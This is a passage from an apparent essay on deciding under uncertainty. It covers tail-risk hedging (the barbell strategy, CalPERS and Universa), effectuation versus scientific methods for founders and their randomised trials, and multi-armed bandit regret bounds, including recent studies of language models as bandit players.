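Taleb usually recommends meeting both conditions with a barbell, which means keeping most resources somewhere very safe and putting the rest into risky bets that can lose only the stake but could gain many times as much. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) points out that an investor with 80% in safe assets can't lose more than 20%, whatever model of returns turns out to be right. The barbell therefore counts as a strategy without a forecast, whereas an investor who puts everything into medium-risk assets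 has to rely on an estimate of how risky they are.

The guarantee depends on the safe assets holding their value. Geman and colleagues assume that they do by treating them as the unit of account, but inflation could still reduce what the money buys.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the gains. Suppose the safe assets earn 2% a year and an ordinary portfolio earns 6%. To match the ordinary portfolio, the risky fifth of the barbell would have to average 22% a year. Geman and colleagues show that a barbell-like distribution of returns emerges if the investor fixes the acceptable losses and the average return, then assumes as little as possible about everything else. But fixing the average return still requires a forecast.

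### What CalPERS paid

An investor can also get a floor by staying in shares and buying put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price. If a share index stands at 100, a put with an exercise price of 70 is far "out of the money", because the index would have to fall by more than 30% for the put to be worth exercising. Such puts are cheap and nearly always expire worthless, so the holder has to keep buying new ones.

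Out-of-the-money index puts can pay off even if the index never falls to the exercise price, because their market value jumps when a crash starts to look likely. Taleb recalls in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that options the trader Victor Niederhoffer had sold for 5 cents were bought back for up to $38 in a panic, although they never came close to being worth exercising.

The best-known buyer of this protection was CalPERS, which manages the pensions of California's state employees. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Calpers Missed a 1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020), the fund hired Universa Investments, which Taleb advises, and LongTail Alpha in 2017. In the year to June 2019, their hedges cost CalPERS about $140 million, or 0.04% of its assets. That August, a consultant reminded the board that the hedges would lose money in normal markets and might one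 day be up 1,000%.

By then Ted Eliopoulos, the investment chief who had started the programme, had left. His successor, Ben Meng, thought it was too expensive. CalPERS gave Universa notice in October, and the position was gone by January 2020. Between February 19 and March 23, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 34%. If CalPERS had kept the Universa hedge, it would have paid more than $1 billion. LongTail had persuaded Meng to keep its hedge longer, and that hedge made several hundred million dollars before it ended on March 31.

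Meng replied, fairly, that people shouldn't judge a decision by its result. They should judge it by whether the price was reasonable, but the parties disagreed about what the price was. BloombergQuint's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's* reports Meng's estimate of 3% to 5% of the protected assets a year, and Universa's of 1% to 1.5%. Dean Curnutt, who advises institutions on such hedges, said in the Bloomberg News article republished by Advisor Perspectives that they can cost 0.5% a year.

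At its peak, the Universa hedge protected about $5 billion of shares, so a $1 billion payout would have been about 20% of the protected amount. This gives a rough idea of how often such a crash would have to happen for the hedge to pay for itself.

| Estimate | Yearly cost of protecting $1 billion | Years of cost that a $200 million payout covers |
|---|---|---|
| Curnutt | $5 million | 40 |
| Universa | $10–15 million | 13–20 |
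| Meng | $30–50 million | 4–7 |

By Universa's figures, the hedge was worth buying if crashes like the one in 2020 happen at least once every 13 years, but by Meng's figures they would have to happen at least once every seven years.

The missed $1 billion was also less than 0.3% of the fund's $350 billion. The S&P 500 fell 12.4% in March, and a fall of that size would have cost CalPERS about $25 billion on its $200 billion of shares. Institutional Investor's *Nassim Taleb and Universa Versus the World* says the programme was meant to grow until it protected about 10% of the fund's shares. It adds that few investment chiefs stay in the job long enough to see such a hedge pay off. Meng also doubted that a fund as large as CalPERS could run the programme effectively.

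### A return of 3,612%

Universa reported in a letter to investors that its tail fund returned 3,612% in March 2020 (Bloomberg, *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March*, 2020). LongTail reported 929%. These are returns on the money in the hedge, which is a very small part of what an investor owns.

Universa recommended a portfolio with 3.33% in its hedge and the rest in the S&P 500. According to Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night*, Universa calculated that this hypothetical portfolio gained 0.4% in March 2020, while the index lost 12.4%. The shares would have taken about 12 percentage points off the portfolio, so the hedge must have added a little over 12. If the entire 3.33% had earned Universa's famous 3,612% return, it would have added 120 points. That return therefore seems to apply to only about a tenth of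 the allocation, or 0.34% of the portfolio.

Breaking even in such a month is an excellent result. Universa also said the portfolio had returned 11.5% a year since March 2008. That period begins six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and ends just after the crash of 2020, so it includes two of the best opportunities for a crash hedge. An investor who started in 2010 and stopped in 2019 would have paid for nearly a decade of protection without a comparable crash.

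### Do the premiums come back?

The investment firm AQR has argued for years that tail insurance costs more than it pays out in the long run. Berger, Nielsen and Villalon (2011) wrote in *Chasing Your Own Tail (Risk)* that both experience and theory suggest this. Sellers of crash insurance lose money when everyone else does, and they want to be paid for that. Index option prices usually imply more variability than the market goes on to show, so an investor who keeps buying these options tends to lose money.

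In 2020 AQR used decades of data to compare how several strategies performed in bad periods lasting from a week to ten years. AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return fire up the black swan* reports that put options did best in short crashes but fell behind in bad periods longer than about three years. One reason, according to The 7 Circles' *Tail Protection Fast or Slow?*, is that puts become more expensive during a crisis, so investors who renew them at that point lose more in the recovery. Taleb called AQR's reports flawed.

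AQR's own preference, set out in *Tail Risk Hedging*, is trend following, which means buying assets that have been rising and selling those that have been falling. It resembles the adaptive plans for the Thames, in that the investor changes course on a signal, and it has the same weakness. Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji (2026), in *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following*, calculate how late the signal comes when it is a weighted average of past returns. If prices have long been rising at a steady rate $g$ and then start to fall at a rate $c$, their formula implies that the signal turns negative after

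$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{g}{c}\right),$$

where $1/\gamma$ is roughly how far back the average looks. With a memory of 60 trading days and a fall as fast as the earlier rise, that takes about 42 days. A trend follower can live with this in a long decline, but a sudden crash does its damage before the investor can react.

In Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji's simulations, a mixture of put options and trend following lost less in the worst outcomes than either did alone. The best mixture varied with their assumptions, and they priced the options with a simplified formula, so the result is a reason to consider combining the two but doesn't show what a real fund would have earned.

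Taleb, who defends tail hedging, objects that the value of ordinary index puts depends more on everyday volatility than on extreme events, so their poor record doesn't show whether puts much further out of the money are overpriced. He may be right, but those puts pay off so rarely that even several decades of data contain only a few informative cases.

His other reply is that the cost of insurance should be weighed against what it allows the investor to own. Suppose shares return 7% a year and bonds 2%. A cautious investor with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds earns 5%. If a hedge makes that investor comfortable holding only shares, and costs 1% to 1.5% a year as Universa says, the return before any payout is 5.5% to 6%. If the hedge costs 3% to 5%, Meng's figure, the return is only 2% to 4%. Payouts would then have to average 1% to 3% a year to bring the return up to 5%. If each payout were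 20%, that would take a crash like that of 2020 every 7 to 20 years.

The argument is sound if the hedge protects the portfolio as well as the bonds would. It may do better in a sudden crash. But in a slow decline, each set of puts can expire before the market has fallen far enough for them to pay out, and an investor who sold bonds to buy more shares could lose more than one who kept the bonds.

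Some long-run evidence also supports the defenders of tail hedging. *Long Volatility Premium* (Dubach, 2026) cites 40 years of data from the asset manager One River, in which an options hedge raised the total return of the S&P 500 and reduced its worst losses. A put is partly a bet against shares, which usually rise, so One River's method cancels that part and keeps the convexity. This suggests that some of the cost AQR measured comes from betting against the market, which a hedger can avoid. One River, AQR and Universa all have a commercial interest in how investors manage risk, and Universa's published results come from letters to its own clients.

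### What convexity is worth

Jensen's inequality guarantees that variability adds something to the average result of a convex exposure, but the amount depends on how variable the input is. For small movements with variance $\sigma^2$ around an average $\mu$, it is approximately

$$\tfrac12 f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2.$$

If the market turns out twice as volatile as expected, the convexity is worth about four times as much. Someone who gets it free doesn't need to know $\sigma$, because the gain can't be negative, but a buyer needs to know it well enough to tell whether the gain exceeds the price. A seller who expects high volatility will charge more. Advisorpedia's *The Cost of Tail Risk Protection* quotes a warning from two AQR researchers, Israelov and Nielsen, that buying an option is not a bet that volatility will increase. The buyer can lose even when volatility rises, if the price already allowed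 for a larger rise.

Tail-risk hedging therefore still requires some forecasting, though of a less demanding kind. A buyer of puts doesn't have to know when the next crash will come or what will cause it, only whether crashes are likely to be more frequent or more severe than the price implies. As with the sea wall, it is enough to know whether the odds are above or below a threshold. Even that is difficult to judge for tail events, because so few have occurred.

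The people who sell these hedges make such judgments too. *Cem Karsan's Kai launches KaiConvex funds with former QVR managers* (Knab, 2026) reported that two new hedging funds would launch on December 1, 2026. Their managers argue that heavy option selling by other investors has changed the pattern of S&P 500 option prices, and they hope to profit from the change. Universa's founder, Mark Spitznagel, goes further and expects a euphoric rally in the AI boom followed by a historic crash, according to Globes' *המשקיע שצופה ראלי מטורף* (2026). He may be right, but Taleb's case for the hedge was supposed to work without such a prediction.

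Convexity is most attractive where its price doesn't already reflect its benefits. In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (2012), Taleb concedes that financial options tend to trade at prices that prevent undue profits, but argues that research is different. A cook who adds a spice to hummus can keep the result if it is better and otherwise loses only a little hummus. Taleb would fund research the same way, dividing the budget equally among as many small trials as possible and keeping whatever works.

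Critics have compared this to buying lottery tickets, which also have a small fixed loss and a large possible gain, but are a bad investment because they cost too much. Taleb answers that the people who sell lottery tickets set a known top prize, while a discovery like penicillin has no such limit. This is a good reason to expect more from research than from a lottery, but the return still depends on how often discoveries come and what each trial costs. Taleb suggests that one trial in a thousand might produce half of all the benefits. If each trial has that chance of a major success, a laboratory that can fund 100 trials has less than a 10% chance of having one, and would need about 3,000 trials to be 95% sure. The laboratory may therefore lose everything it spends, even though it knows that amount in advance.

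## Expert entrepreneurs who start from means instead of forecasts

Many experienced entrepreneurs seem to choose projects much as Taleb would fund research, by deciding in advance how much they can afford to lose. In 2001 the management scholar Saras Sarasvathy called this approach effectuation and contrasted it with causation, which business schools usually teach. Someone using causation picks a goal, predicts how well each way of reaching it would work, and chooses the best. Someone using effectuation starts with what they already have and looks for goals they could reach with it.

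Sarasvathy argues that people have less need to predict events they can influence, not that successful founders have unusual foresight. Her argument matters most when a founder is creating a new market, because much of the information needed for a forecast doesn't exist until the market does.

### Twenty-seven founders think aloud

Sarasvathy based the theory on a study of 27 founders. According to EBSCO's *Effectuation Theory*, each had at least 15 years of successful experience, had started several companies, including failures, and had taken at least one public. Their companies made products ranging from toys to steel and had revenues of $200 million to more than $6 billion.

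She gave them all the same problems about starting a company around an imaginary product, a computer game about entrepreneurship, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. She then classified the reasoning in the transcripts as causal or effectual. The *Effectuation Publications Library* reports that more than 63% of the founders used effectuation over 75% of the time. That is about 17 of the 27, so the other ten or so relied on causal reasoning at least a quarter of the time. Most of these founders preferred not to rely on prediction, but the figures don't show that they did without it entirely.

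*Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) compared the 27 founders with 37 MBA students. The students tended to "go by the textbook". The founders thought of more possible markets and gave less attention to predictive information such as market research. They also focused more on making do with what they had, investing only what they could afford to lose, and finding partners.

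But the students had recently been reading the textbook, were younger and had much less business experience, and any of these differences could explain the result. Dew, Read and colleagues (2018) addressed part of this problem in *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* by comparing expert founders with expert managers, and again reported differences. Neither comparison shows which way of thinking leads to better companies, because the company in the exercise was imaginary.

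### A restaurant planned both ways

Sarasvathy gives the example of an Indian fast-food restaurant called Curry in a Hurry. A founder using causation would survey the city's diners, divide them into groups, choose the most promising group and estimate its demand. She would then write a business plan, raise the money and open wherever the forecast looked best.

A founder using effectuation would ask who she is, what she knows and whom she knows. Suppose she can cook, has friends who work in offices, and can afford to lose $6,000. She might start by selling lunches to her friends' colleagues. If a café owner offers her a counter in return for a share of the sales, she takes the owner on as a partner, and the business becomes whatever they can agree on. If customers turn out to want cooking lessons more than lunch, she may start teaching.

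These steps illustrate the theory's main principles: start from the means at hand, risk only an affordable loss, bring in partners who commit something of their own, and use surprises. A fifth principle, to control events instead of predicting them, sums up the other four.

Messinese (2022), in *Essays on predictive and non-predictive strategies*, has a model that helps to show why the affordable loss matters. If success would bring a gain of $s$, failure a loss of $L$, and the chance of success is $p$, going ahead is worthwhile on average when $ps$ is greater than $(1-p)L$, or

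$$p > \frac{L}{s+L}.$$

Suppose the restaurant would lose $300,000 if it failed and gain $600,000 if it succeeded. The founder should open it only if she thinks its chance of success is above 33%. If she instead risks $6,000 on lunches that could eventually lead to the same $600,000, the threshold falls to 1%. Almost any promising idea would meet that threshold, so she hardly needs a forecast.

But selling lunches may lead only to a small lunch business. If the most she could gain from it were $12,000, the threshold would be back at 33%. Limiting the loss therefore reduces the need for a forecast only if it reduces the potential gain by a smaller proportion. The expandable garage met this condition because its owner could add floors later. A strict limit can also end a good project, because a founder who has spent her $6,000 is supposed to stop even if sales have just started to rise.

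### Evidence from existing companies

In *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance*, Read, Song and Smit (2009) combined data on 9,897 new ventures from articles in one journal and found that three of the principles were positively related to performance. This is weak evidence that the principles caused the success. A company that is already doing well can attract partners more easily, for example, so success may have led companies to follow the principles instead.

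Later reviews could draw on studies of effectuation itself, but the evidence remained unsettled. *The effectiveness of effectuation* (2021) describes the evidence as scattered and controversial, and examines when effectuation helps. *The impact of decision-making styles* (2022) covers both effectuation and causation, pooling 31 studies with a total of 11,600 respondents or firms. Pooling gives a more precise estimate of the relationship, but it can't correct for a cause that none of the studies measured. The evidence for business planning, the conventional alternative, is also inconsistent.

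The sample behind the theory also has a serious survivorship problem. Sarasvathy included founders who had seen companies fail, but nobody whose career had failed, since each had taken a company public. If unsuccessful founders avoid prediction just as often, the habit doesn't explain success. A sample of 27 winners would look the same even if effectuation ruins most of those who try it and makes a few very rich.

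Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015), in *Effectuation as Ineffectual*, used a three-step framework for assessing theories and found effectuation underdeveloped. They thought it described what entrepreneurs do without explaining it, made too little use of earlier research, and didn't specify clearly when it applied. Researchers sympathetic to effectuation have admitted that it is hard to turn a theory about how people think into behaviour that an observer can measure consistently.

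Sarasvathy and her co-authors replied in *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)* (2016) that the critics were attacking a straw man. They argued that effectuation is a pragmatist theory, which people should judge by its usefulness in practice. They said the critics had instead applied the standards of positivism, which treats a theory as a set of general laws to test. Gupta, Chiles and McMullen (2016), in *A Process Perspective on Evaluating and Conducting Effectual Entrepreneurship Research*, defended effectuation as a process theory, one about how events unfold over time. Arend and his co-authors answered that their framework applied to pragmatist and process theories too.

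The pragmatist reply is reasonable when the method only describes how experts think, but it is much less help once teachers recommend the method to beginners. Sarasvathy (2024) writes in *Effectuation* that the method has become the basis for educating entrepreneurs and managers. Researchers can test whether it is useful in practice by teaching it to some founders and not to others.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

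Most of the randomised trials in this field have tested a rival method. Arnaldo Camuffo and Alfonso Gambardella of Bocconi University, with colleagues, teach founders to behave like scientists. The founders write down a theory of why their idea should make money, derive hypotheses from it, and test them. They decide in advance what result would count as a failure, which serves the same purpose as the trigger in an adaptive flood plan.

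*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reports the first trial, in which all 116 Italian start-ups received ten sessions of general business training and half also learned the scientific method. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) later combined four trials with 759 founders. The table shows the effect of the scientific training, using figures from *Unleashing the value of a “scientific approach” to entrepreneurship* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz, 2026).

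| | First trial (116) | Four trials (759) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the project | +3.5 points | +9.8 points |
| Changed direction | Radical changes up 1.6 points | One change up 8.3 points, two changes up 3.7 |
| Cumulative revenue | +€2,666 | +€6,999 |

The second column includes the founders from the first trial, so it isn't a completely separate test. But its larger sample shows more clearly that scientific training made founders more likely to change direction once or twice, rather than never or at least three times.

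More closures can be a good result, because closing a hopeless project early saves time and money. In one of these trials, 40% of the trained founders had stopped within nine months, against 35% of the others, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab. Nobody can observe what the closed companies would have earned, but there is some evidence that the founders closed the right ones. In two trials with 382 founders in total, those with scientific training judged the value of their projects more accurately. They also came up with more new ideas and turned a higher share of their projects into companies.

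Novelli and Spina (2024), in *Making business model decisions like scientists*, found that the training had no clear effect on revenue on average among the 261 founders in the London trial. Trained founders with a well-developed business earned more than similar untrained founders, while trained founders with only a rough idea earned less. Effectuation is supposed to help this second group most.

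### The two methods in one trial

Camuffo and his co-authors list nine papers on trials of scientific training, and only one of the trials included a group trained in effectuation. *Design-based and theory-based approaches to strategic decisions*, by Gambardella and Messinese, reports this trial of 308 Italian start-ups, which began in 2020. According to Messinese's thesis, every founder received eight online sessions totalling 24 hours, and about 70% of the material was the same for everyone. In the remaining material, 102 start-ups learned to state and test theories, while 105 learned effectuation, which meant setting an affordable loss, winning early commitments from partners and making use of surprises. The other 101 were taught no particular method.

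Two of the start-ups show the difference. The founder of Talia wanted to sell sustainable clothes from small Italian brands online. She expected young women to search for such clothes, distrust the big websites' claims and prefer local brands. She also thought the brands needed a new place to sell. Her interviews, surveys and tests showed that young women trusted the big websites more than she had expected and that few of them searched for sustainable clothes. Many of the brands already had their own websites and didn't want to join another. She gave up the idea.

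The founder of Kora wanted to sell made-to-measure swimwear. She decided how much time and money she could lose, persuaded an aunt who was a dressmaker to sew the first pieces, and convinced an influencer to join the venture. She couldn't sell the collection, and potential customers criticised it harshly, but she was still within her limit and kept going. The company was in business when Messinese wrote his thesis.

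The whole sample showed the same contrast. Founders with scientific training were 6.4 percentage points more likely to close their project than founders who had learned no particular method, and those trained in effectuation were 5.3 points less likely. In groups of about 100, these differences amount to only six and five start-ups. About 29% of all the start-ups in Messinese's data closed, and at that rate a simple comparison would often show differences of this size by chance. It would show a gap as large as the 11.7 points between the two trained groups about once in 15 trials. The thesis reports stronger statistical results, but it calculates its margins of error from the classes of just four instructors, and with so few classes that method can make results look more certain than they are.

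The revenue figures are even less certain. In the thesis, start-ups with scientific training earned about €3,500 more on average than those trained in effectuation. The effectuation group earned almost the same as the group with no method. But most of the 308 start-ups had no revenue at all, and the most successful one earned €124,000, so three start-ups of that size would be enough to produce the whole €3,500 gap.

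Gambardella and Messinese conclude that effectuation, which they call the design-based approach, produces lower average results but more breakthroughs. Costa reports in *The Two Opposing Strategies for Decision-Making in Uncertain Conditions* that among start-ups based on patents, those trained in effectuation earned more than €17,000 on average. That fits the theory, since these start-ups probably faced the most uncertainty, but one lucky company could also produce such a result. In a subgroup of ten, a single start-up earning €124,000 would raise the average by €12,400.

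Supporters of effectuation could reasonably say that the trial was a poor test of it. Only about seven of the 24 hours differed between the groups, and the founders were beginners, not experts with 15 years of contacts. They also had to find partners during a pandemic. Sarasvathy argues in *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments* that hypothesis testing takes the market as given, while committed partners can change it. Such changes may take longer than the year and a half that the researchers followed the start-ups. The group that ran the trial also developed the scientific method for start-ups. Camuffo and his co-authors acknowledge that much of the evidence for their approach comes from a small circle of researchers, including themselves, and suggest that effectuation may work better in very turbulent markets.

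### Avoiding forecasts or limiting losses

This evidence doesn't show that founders earn more by avoiding forecasts. The effectuation group learned several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of ignoring predictions from that of limiting losses or finding partners. Researchers could separate the first two by teaching some founders to set an affordable loss, some to test hypotheses, and some to do both, but none of the nine papers reports such a trial.

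The closest evidence comes from trials that taught some founders only to run experiments and others to state a theory first. In eight of these trials, with 1,556 founders in eight countries, those who started with a theory had 1.7 times the sales growth of those who only experimented, and experimenting alone brought no significant short-term benefit. In a similar trial with 151 entrepreneurs in Tanzania, those who began with a theory earned about $1,500 more profit, though the difference in revenue was unclear.

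Founders therefore seem to learn more from what happens when they state what they expect and why. These predictions are more modest than a sales forecast for a restaurant that doesn't exist, because the founder can check them before spending much. The case for limiting losses is still mainly arithmetic, and it holds when a small first step leaves most of the possible gain open.

The two methods are also easier to combine than people in the debate suggest. A founder can use an affordable loss to limit how much she spends on testing an idea, but she still has to decide which results should make her stop sooner. If Kora's founder had also decided in advance how many swimsuits she needed to sell, she might have closed the company before reaching her limit. She would have saved money if the idea was bad, but lost a working business if it was good.

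## Slot machines: the measured cost of not knowing the environment

A founder who closes one project to start another never learns what the first would have earned. Mathematicians study the same choice in a simpler setting, where they can calculate how much a player loses by not knowing the payouts. The player has $K$ slot machines and $T$ pulls. Each machine has its own average payout, which she doesn't know, and after each pull she sees only what that machine paid that time. This is called the multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine.

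Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) traces the bandit problem to a 1933 paper on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which works best. Websites now use methods for this problem to decide which advertisement to show.

The player's regret here is the total gap, over all $T$ pulls, between her winnings and those of someone who always pulled the machine with the highest average. If machine $i$ pays $\Delta_i$ less per pull than the best one, and she pulls it $N_i$ times, her expected regret is

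$$R_T = \sum_i \Delta_i\,E[N_i].$$

Every pull of a worse machine adds to the regret, but a gambler who tries the machines too little may settle on the wrong one.

Suppose two machines give payouts between 0 and 1, and one pays 0.1 more on average. A player with a million pulls could test both equally and then stay with whichever did better. A formula in Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) implies that the test should last about 3,700 pulls. Half of them go to the worse machine, which loses the player about 184 in payouts. If the difference is only 0.01, the test takes about 184,000 pulls and the loss rises to about 920. The loss is larger because the player needs about fifty times as many pulls to tell the machines apart, while each pull of the worse machine loses a tenth as much.

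### An optimistic rule

To plan that test, the player has to know the number of pulls and the difference between the machines. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) requires neither. She pulls every machine once. Before each later pull $t$, she gives each machine a score,

$$\text{average payout so far} + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is how often she has pulled it, and then pulls the machine with the highest score.

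The second term is a bonus that is larger for machines she has pulled less often. Suppose that after 100 pulls machine A has averaged 0.6 over 80 pulls and machine B has averaged 0.5 over 20. Their bonuses are about 0.29 and 0.59, so B scores 1.09 against 0.89 and she pulls B. In effect she treats each machine as if it were about as good as the evidence allows. She gains by pulling B if it is good, and otherwise the extra pulls shrink its bonus until she goes back to A. A machine's bonus grows slowly with $\ln t$ while she isn't pulling it, so she never abandons one for good.

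Seldin proves that the regret of this rule is at most

$$6\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

With two machines that differ by 0.1, that is about 830 over a million pulls, or less than 0.1% of them.

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that logarithmic growth is unavoidable. For machines that pay either 1 or 0, with probabilities $\mu_i$ and a best probability $\mu^*$, the regret of any rule that does reasonably well in every casino eventually grows at least as fast as

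$$\ln T \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i}{k_i}, \qquad k_i=\mu_i\,(\ln \mu_i-\ln \mu^*)+(1-\mu_i)\,\bigl(\ln(1-\mu_i)-\ln(1-\mu^*)\bigr).$$

The quantity $k_i$ measures how quickly payouts reveal the difference between machine $i$ and the best one. (The condition about every casino rules out strategies like always pulling the first machine, which works perfectly if that machine is best and very badly otherwise.) If the machines pay out 50% and 60% of the time, the formula gives about 680 pulls of the worse machine in a million, and a regret of about 68. UCB's guaranteed upper limit on regret is twelve times as high, but later versions of the rule reach the Lai–Robbins rate.

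These figures are averages, so a few games can still go very badly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that UCB has a small chance of regret proportional to $T$, and that this chance shrinks fairly slowly as the game gets longer.

### Rules for a rigged casino

UCB is designed for machines whose average payouts never change. If the casino's owner can set every payout and knows the player's fixed rule, the owner can predict each pull, make that machine pay nothing and make another one pay. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that the player's regret can then reach at least $T/2$. The player can prevent this by choosing machines at random, with odds that depend on the results so far.

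Hedge is a rule of this kind for someone who sees, after every round, what each option would have paid, as an investor does with shares. The options can be whole strategies. All $N$ of them start with a weight of 1. In each round the player picks one at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. She then multiplies the weight of every strategy by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is what that strategy lost in the round (between 0 and 1) and $\eta$ sets how fast she reacts. With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, her expected regret against the best single strategy is at most

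$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.074. A strategy whose total loss is 10 higher than another's has about half its weight, and one whose loss is 100 higher has less than a thousandth. The bound on regret is about 186, or 1.9% of the number of rounds. With a million strategies, it is about 263, or 2.6%. The bound is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so squaring that number raises the bound by only 41%.

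A planner can therefore consider almost any number of rival forecasts with little added regret. But this only works if she can score every strategy after every round. The Environment Agency can't, because it will never find out how a barrier it didn't build would have performed.

A player who sees only what her own machine paid can use Exp3, which is Hedge with estimated losses. When she pulls a machine, she divides its loss by the probability she had given it, and she records a loss of zero for all the others. If a machine had a 10% chance of being chosen and lost 0.5, she records 5. In the other nine rounds out of ten she records nothing, so over many rounds the estimates average 0.5, which is correct. They are much noisier than real observations, though, and the bound rises to

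$$\sqrt{2KT\ln K}.$$

The number of options now matters a lot. With a million machines and 10,000 pulls, the player can try at most one machine in a hundred, and the bound is far larger than the number of pulls, so it guarantees nothing.

A player between these two cases has $N$ strategies that each recommend one of $K$ machines, and she sees only what the chosen machine paid. A variant of Exp3 guarantees her a regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln N}$. With 10 machines and 10,000 pulls, that is about 1,180 for 1,000 strategies and 1,660 for a million, so adding strategies still raises the bound fairly little when they share a few machines. Seldin cites a 2025 proof by Chase and colleagues that no rule can guarantee regret of a lower order than $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$, which an existing method achieves.

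Exp3 protects against a rigged casino but eventually does worse than UCB in an honest one. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) compared the two rules on honest machines that paid out 50% and 60% of the time, in games of up to 10 million pulls. Exp3's regret was about the same as UCB's or lower in the short run, but higher in the long run. The standard guarantees for two such machines follow the same pattern.

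| Pulls | UCB guarantee | Exp3 guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 553 | 167 |
| 10,000,000 | 968 | 5,266 |

Like the shipper's lost cargo, the extra regret in a long, honest game is a loss accepted in exchange for robustness. Guaranteeing the result of a single game, and not only the average, means accepting still more regret. With 10 machines and a million pulls, Exp3's average regret is at most about 6,800, while a modified version given by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi keeps regret below about 43,000 in 99% of games.

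### A minimum that no rule can beat

Lai and Robbins's result describes a fixed set of machines and a very long game. If someone may choose the machines to suit the length of the game, no rule can guarantee a regret below the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, even when the casino is honest. In the proof, every machine pays out half the time except one, which pays slightly more often, by about $\sqrt{K/T}$. At least one machine gets no more than $T/K$ pulls, and over that many pulls luck alone can shift its average by about as much. The player therefore can't reliably find the better machine, and missing it costs her about

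$$T\times\sqrt{\frac{K}{T}}=\sqrt{KT}.$$

The exact minimum that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove is a twentieth of this. For 10 machines the figures are as follows.

| Pulls | $\sqrt{KT}$ | Share of pulls | Proven minimum | Exp3 guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 32% | 1.6 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 316 | 3.2% | 16 | 679 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,162 | 0.3% | 158 | 6,786 |

In a short game, not knowing the machines may cost the player a large part of what she could have won. In a long one it costs very little per pull, even though the total keeps growing. (Researchers have since found a rule that removes the logarithm from Exp3's guarantee, so the true worst case is known up to a constant factor.)

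The minimum applies to every possible method of choosing the next pull from past payouts, including calculations too long for any computer. If two casinos would probably have produced the same payouts so far, the player can't work out which one she is in, however long she thinks about those payouts. More computing can help her use the evidence she has, but she needs more pulls to get more evidence.

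Seldin describes a variation in which the player can pull one machine and look at the payout of another. She still sees only one payout per round, but in an honest casino her regret stops growing with time. In the ordinary game it keeps growing because she has to pull a machine she suspects is worse in order to learn about it.

Prior knowledge also reduces regret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example, worked out here for 101 machines and 100 pulls. The player knows that the first machine always pays 0.99, that one of the others always pays 1, and that the rest pay nothing. The sensible plan, and the one a Bayesian would choose, is to stay on the first machine, for a regret of 1. Under Thompson sampling, a popular rule from the 1933 paper, she would instead draw one possible casino at random before each pull, according to its current probability, and play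 the best machine in it. On average she would try about 50 worthless machines before finding the best one, for a regret of about 50. Thompson sampling has excellent guarantees on regret in long games, but a rule with such guarantees can still do badly in a short game about which the player already knows a lot.

### Language models as players

A language model usually has some knowledge before its first pull, because the options' names can suggest which one is good. Researchers have used bandits as a simple test of whether such models explore. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested models without training them for the task, giving them the description of the machines and the history of pulls in the prompt. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which presents a way to improve exploration without training, compares language models with UCB and Thompson sampling. One of its measures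 is the share of games in which the player never chooses the best machine in the second half. A high share means the player often settled too early on a worse machine, which UCB's bonus is meant to prevent.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested the effect of names. The model chose among three options with high, medium and low average payouts, presented as slot machines, farm decisions or clothing to recommend. The study concludes that the model's existing associations with the names bias its exploration. UCB uses only the payouts, which is safer when the names are misleading but wastes useful information when they are not.

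An algorithm can use such hints and still limit the damage from bad ones. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) describes a system that helps people choose a language model by adding a bonus, based on their written comments, to a UCB score. If the comments favour the best option over its nearest rival by one unit, the upper bound on regret falls by one unit, and it rises by at most the same amount if they favour the wrong option. These changes add up over the rounds, so comments that kept misleading the system to the same degree could still cause substantial regret in a long game.

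Language models seem most useful when the payouts depend on text. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) tested agents that use a language model to estimate payouts and the uncertainty of those estimates. One such agent had the lowest average regret in both tasks where language mattered, at 2.6 and 35.6. In a numerical task with a curved relationship between situations and payouts, the regret of a version of UCB that assumes a straight-line relationship grew in proportion to time. UCB's guarantee depends on its assumptions being correct. The comparison used five runs per task, so it is better evidence of such large failures than of small differences between agents.

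### The best machine is not a clairvoyant

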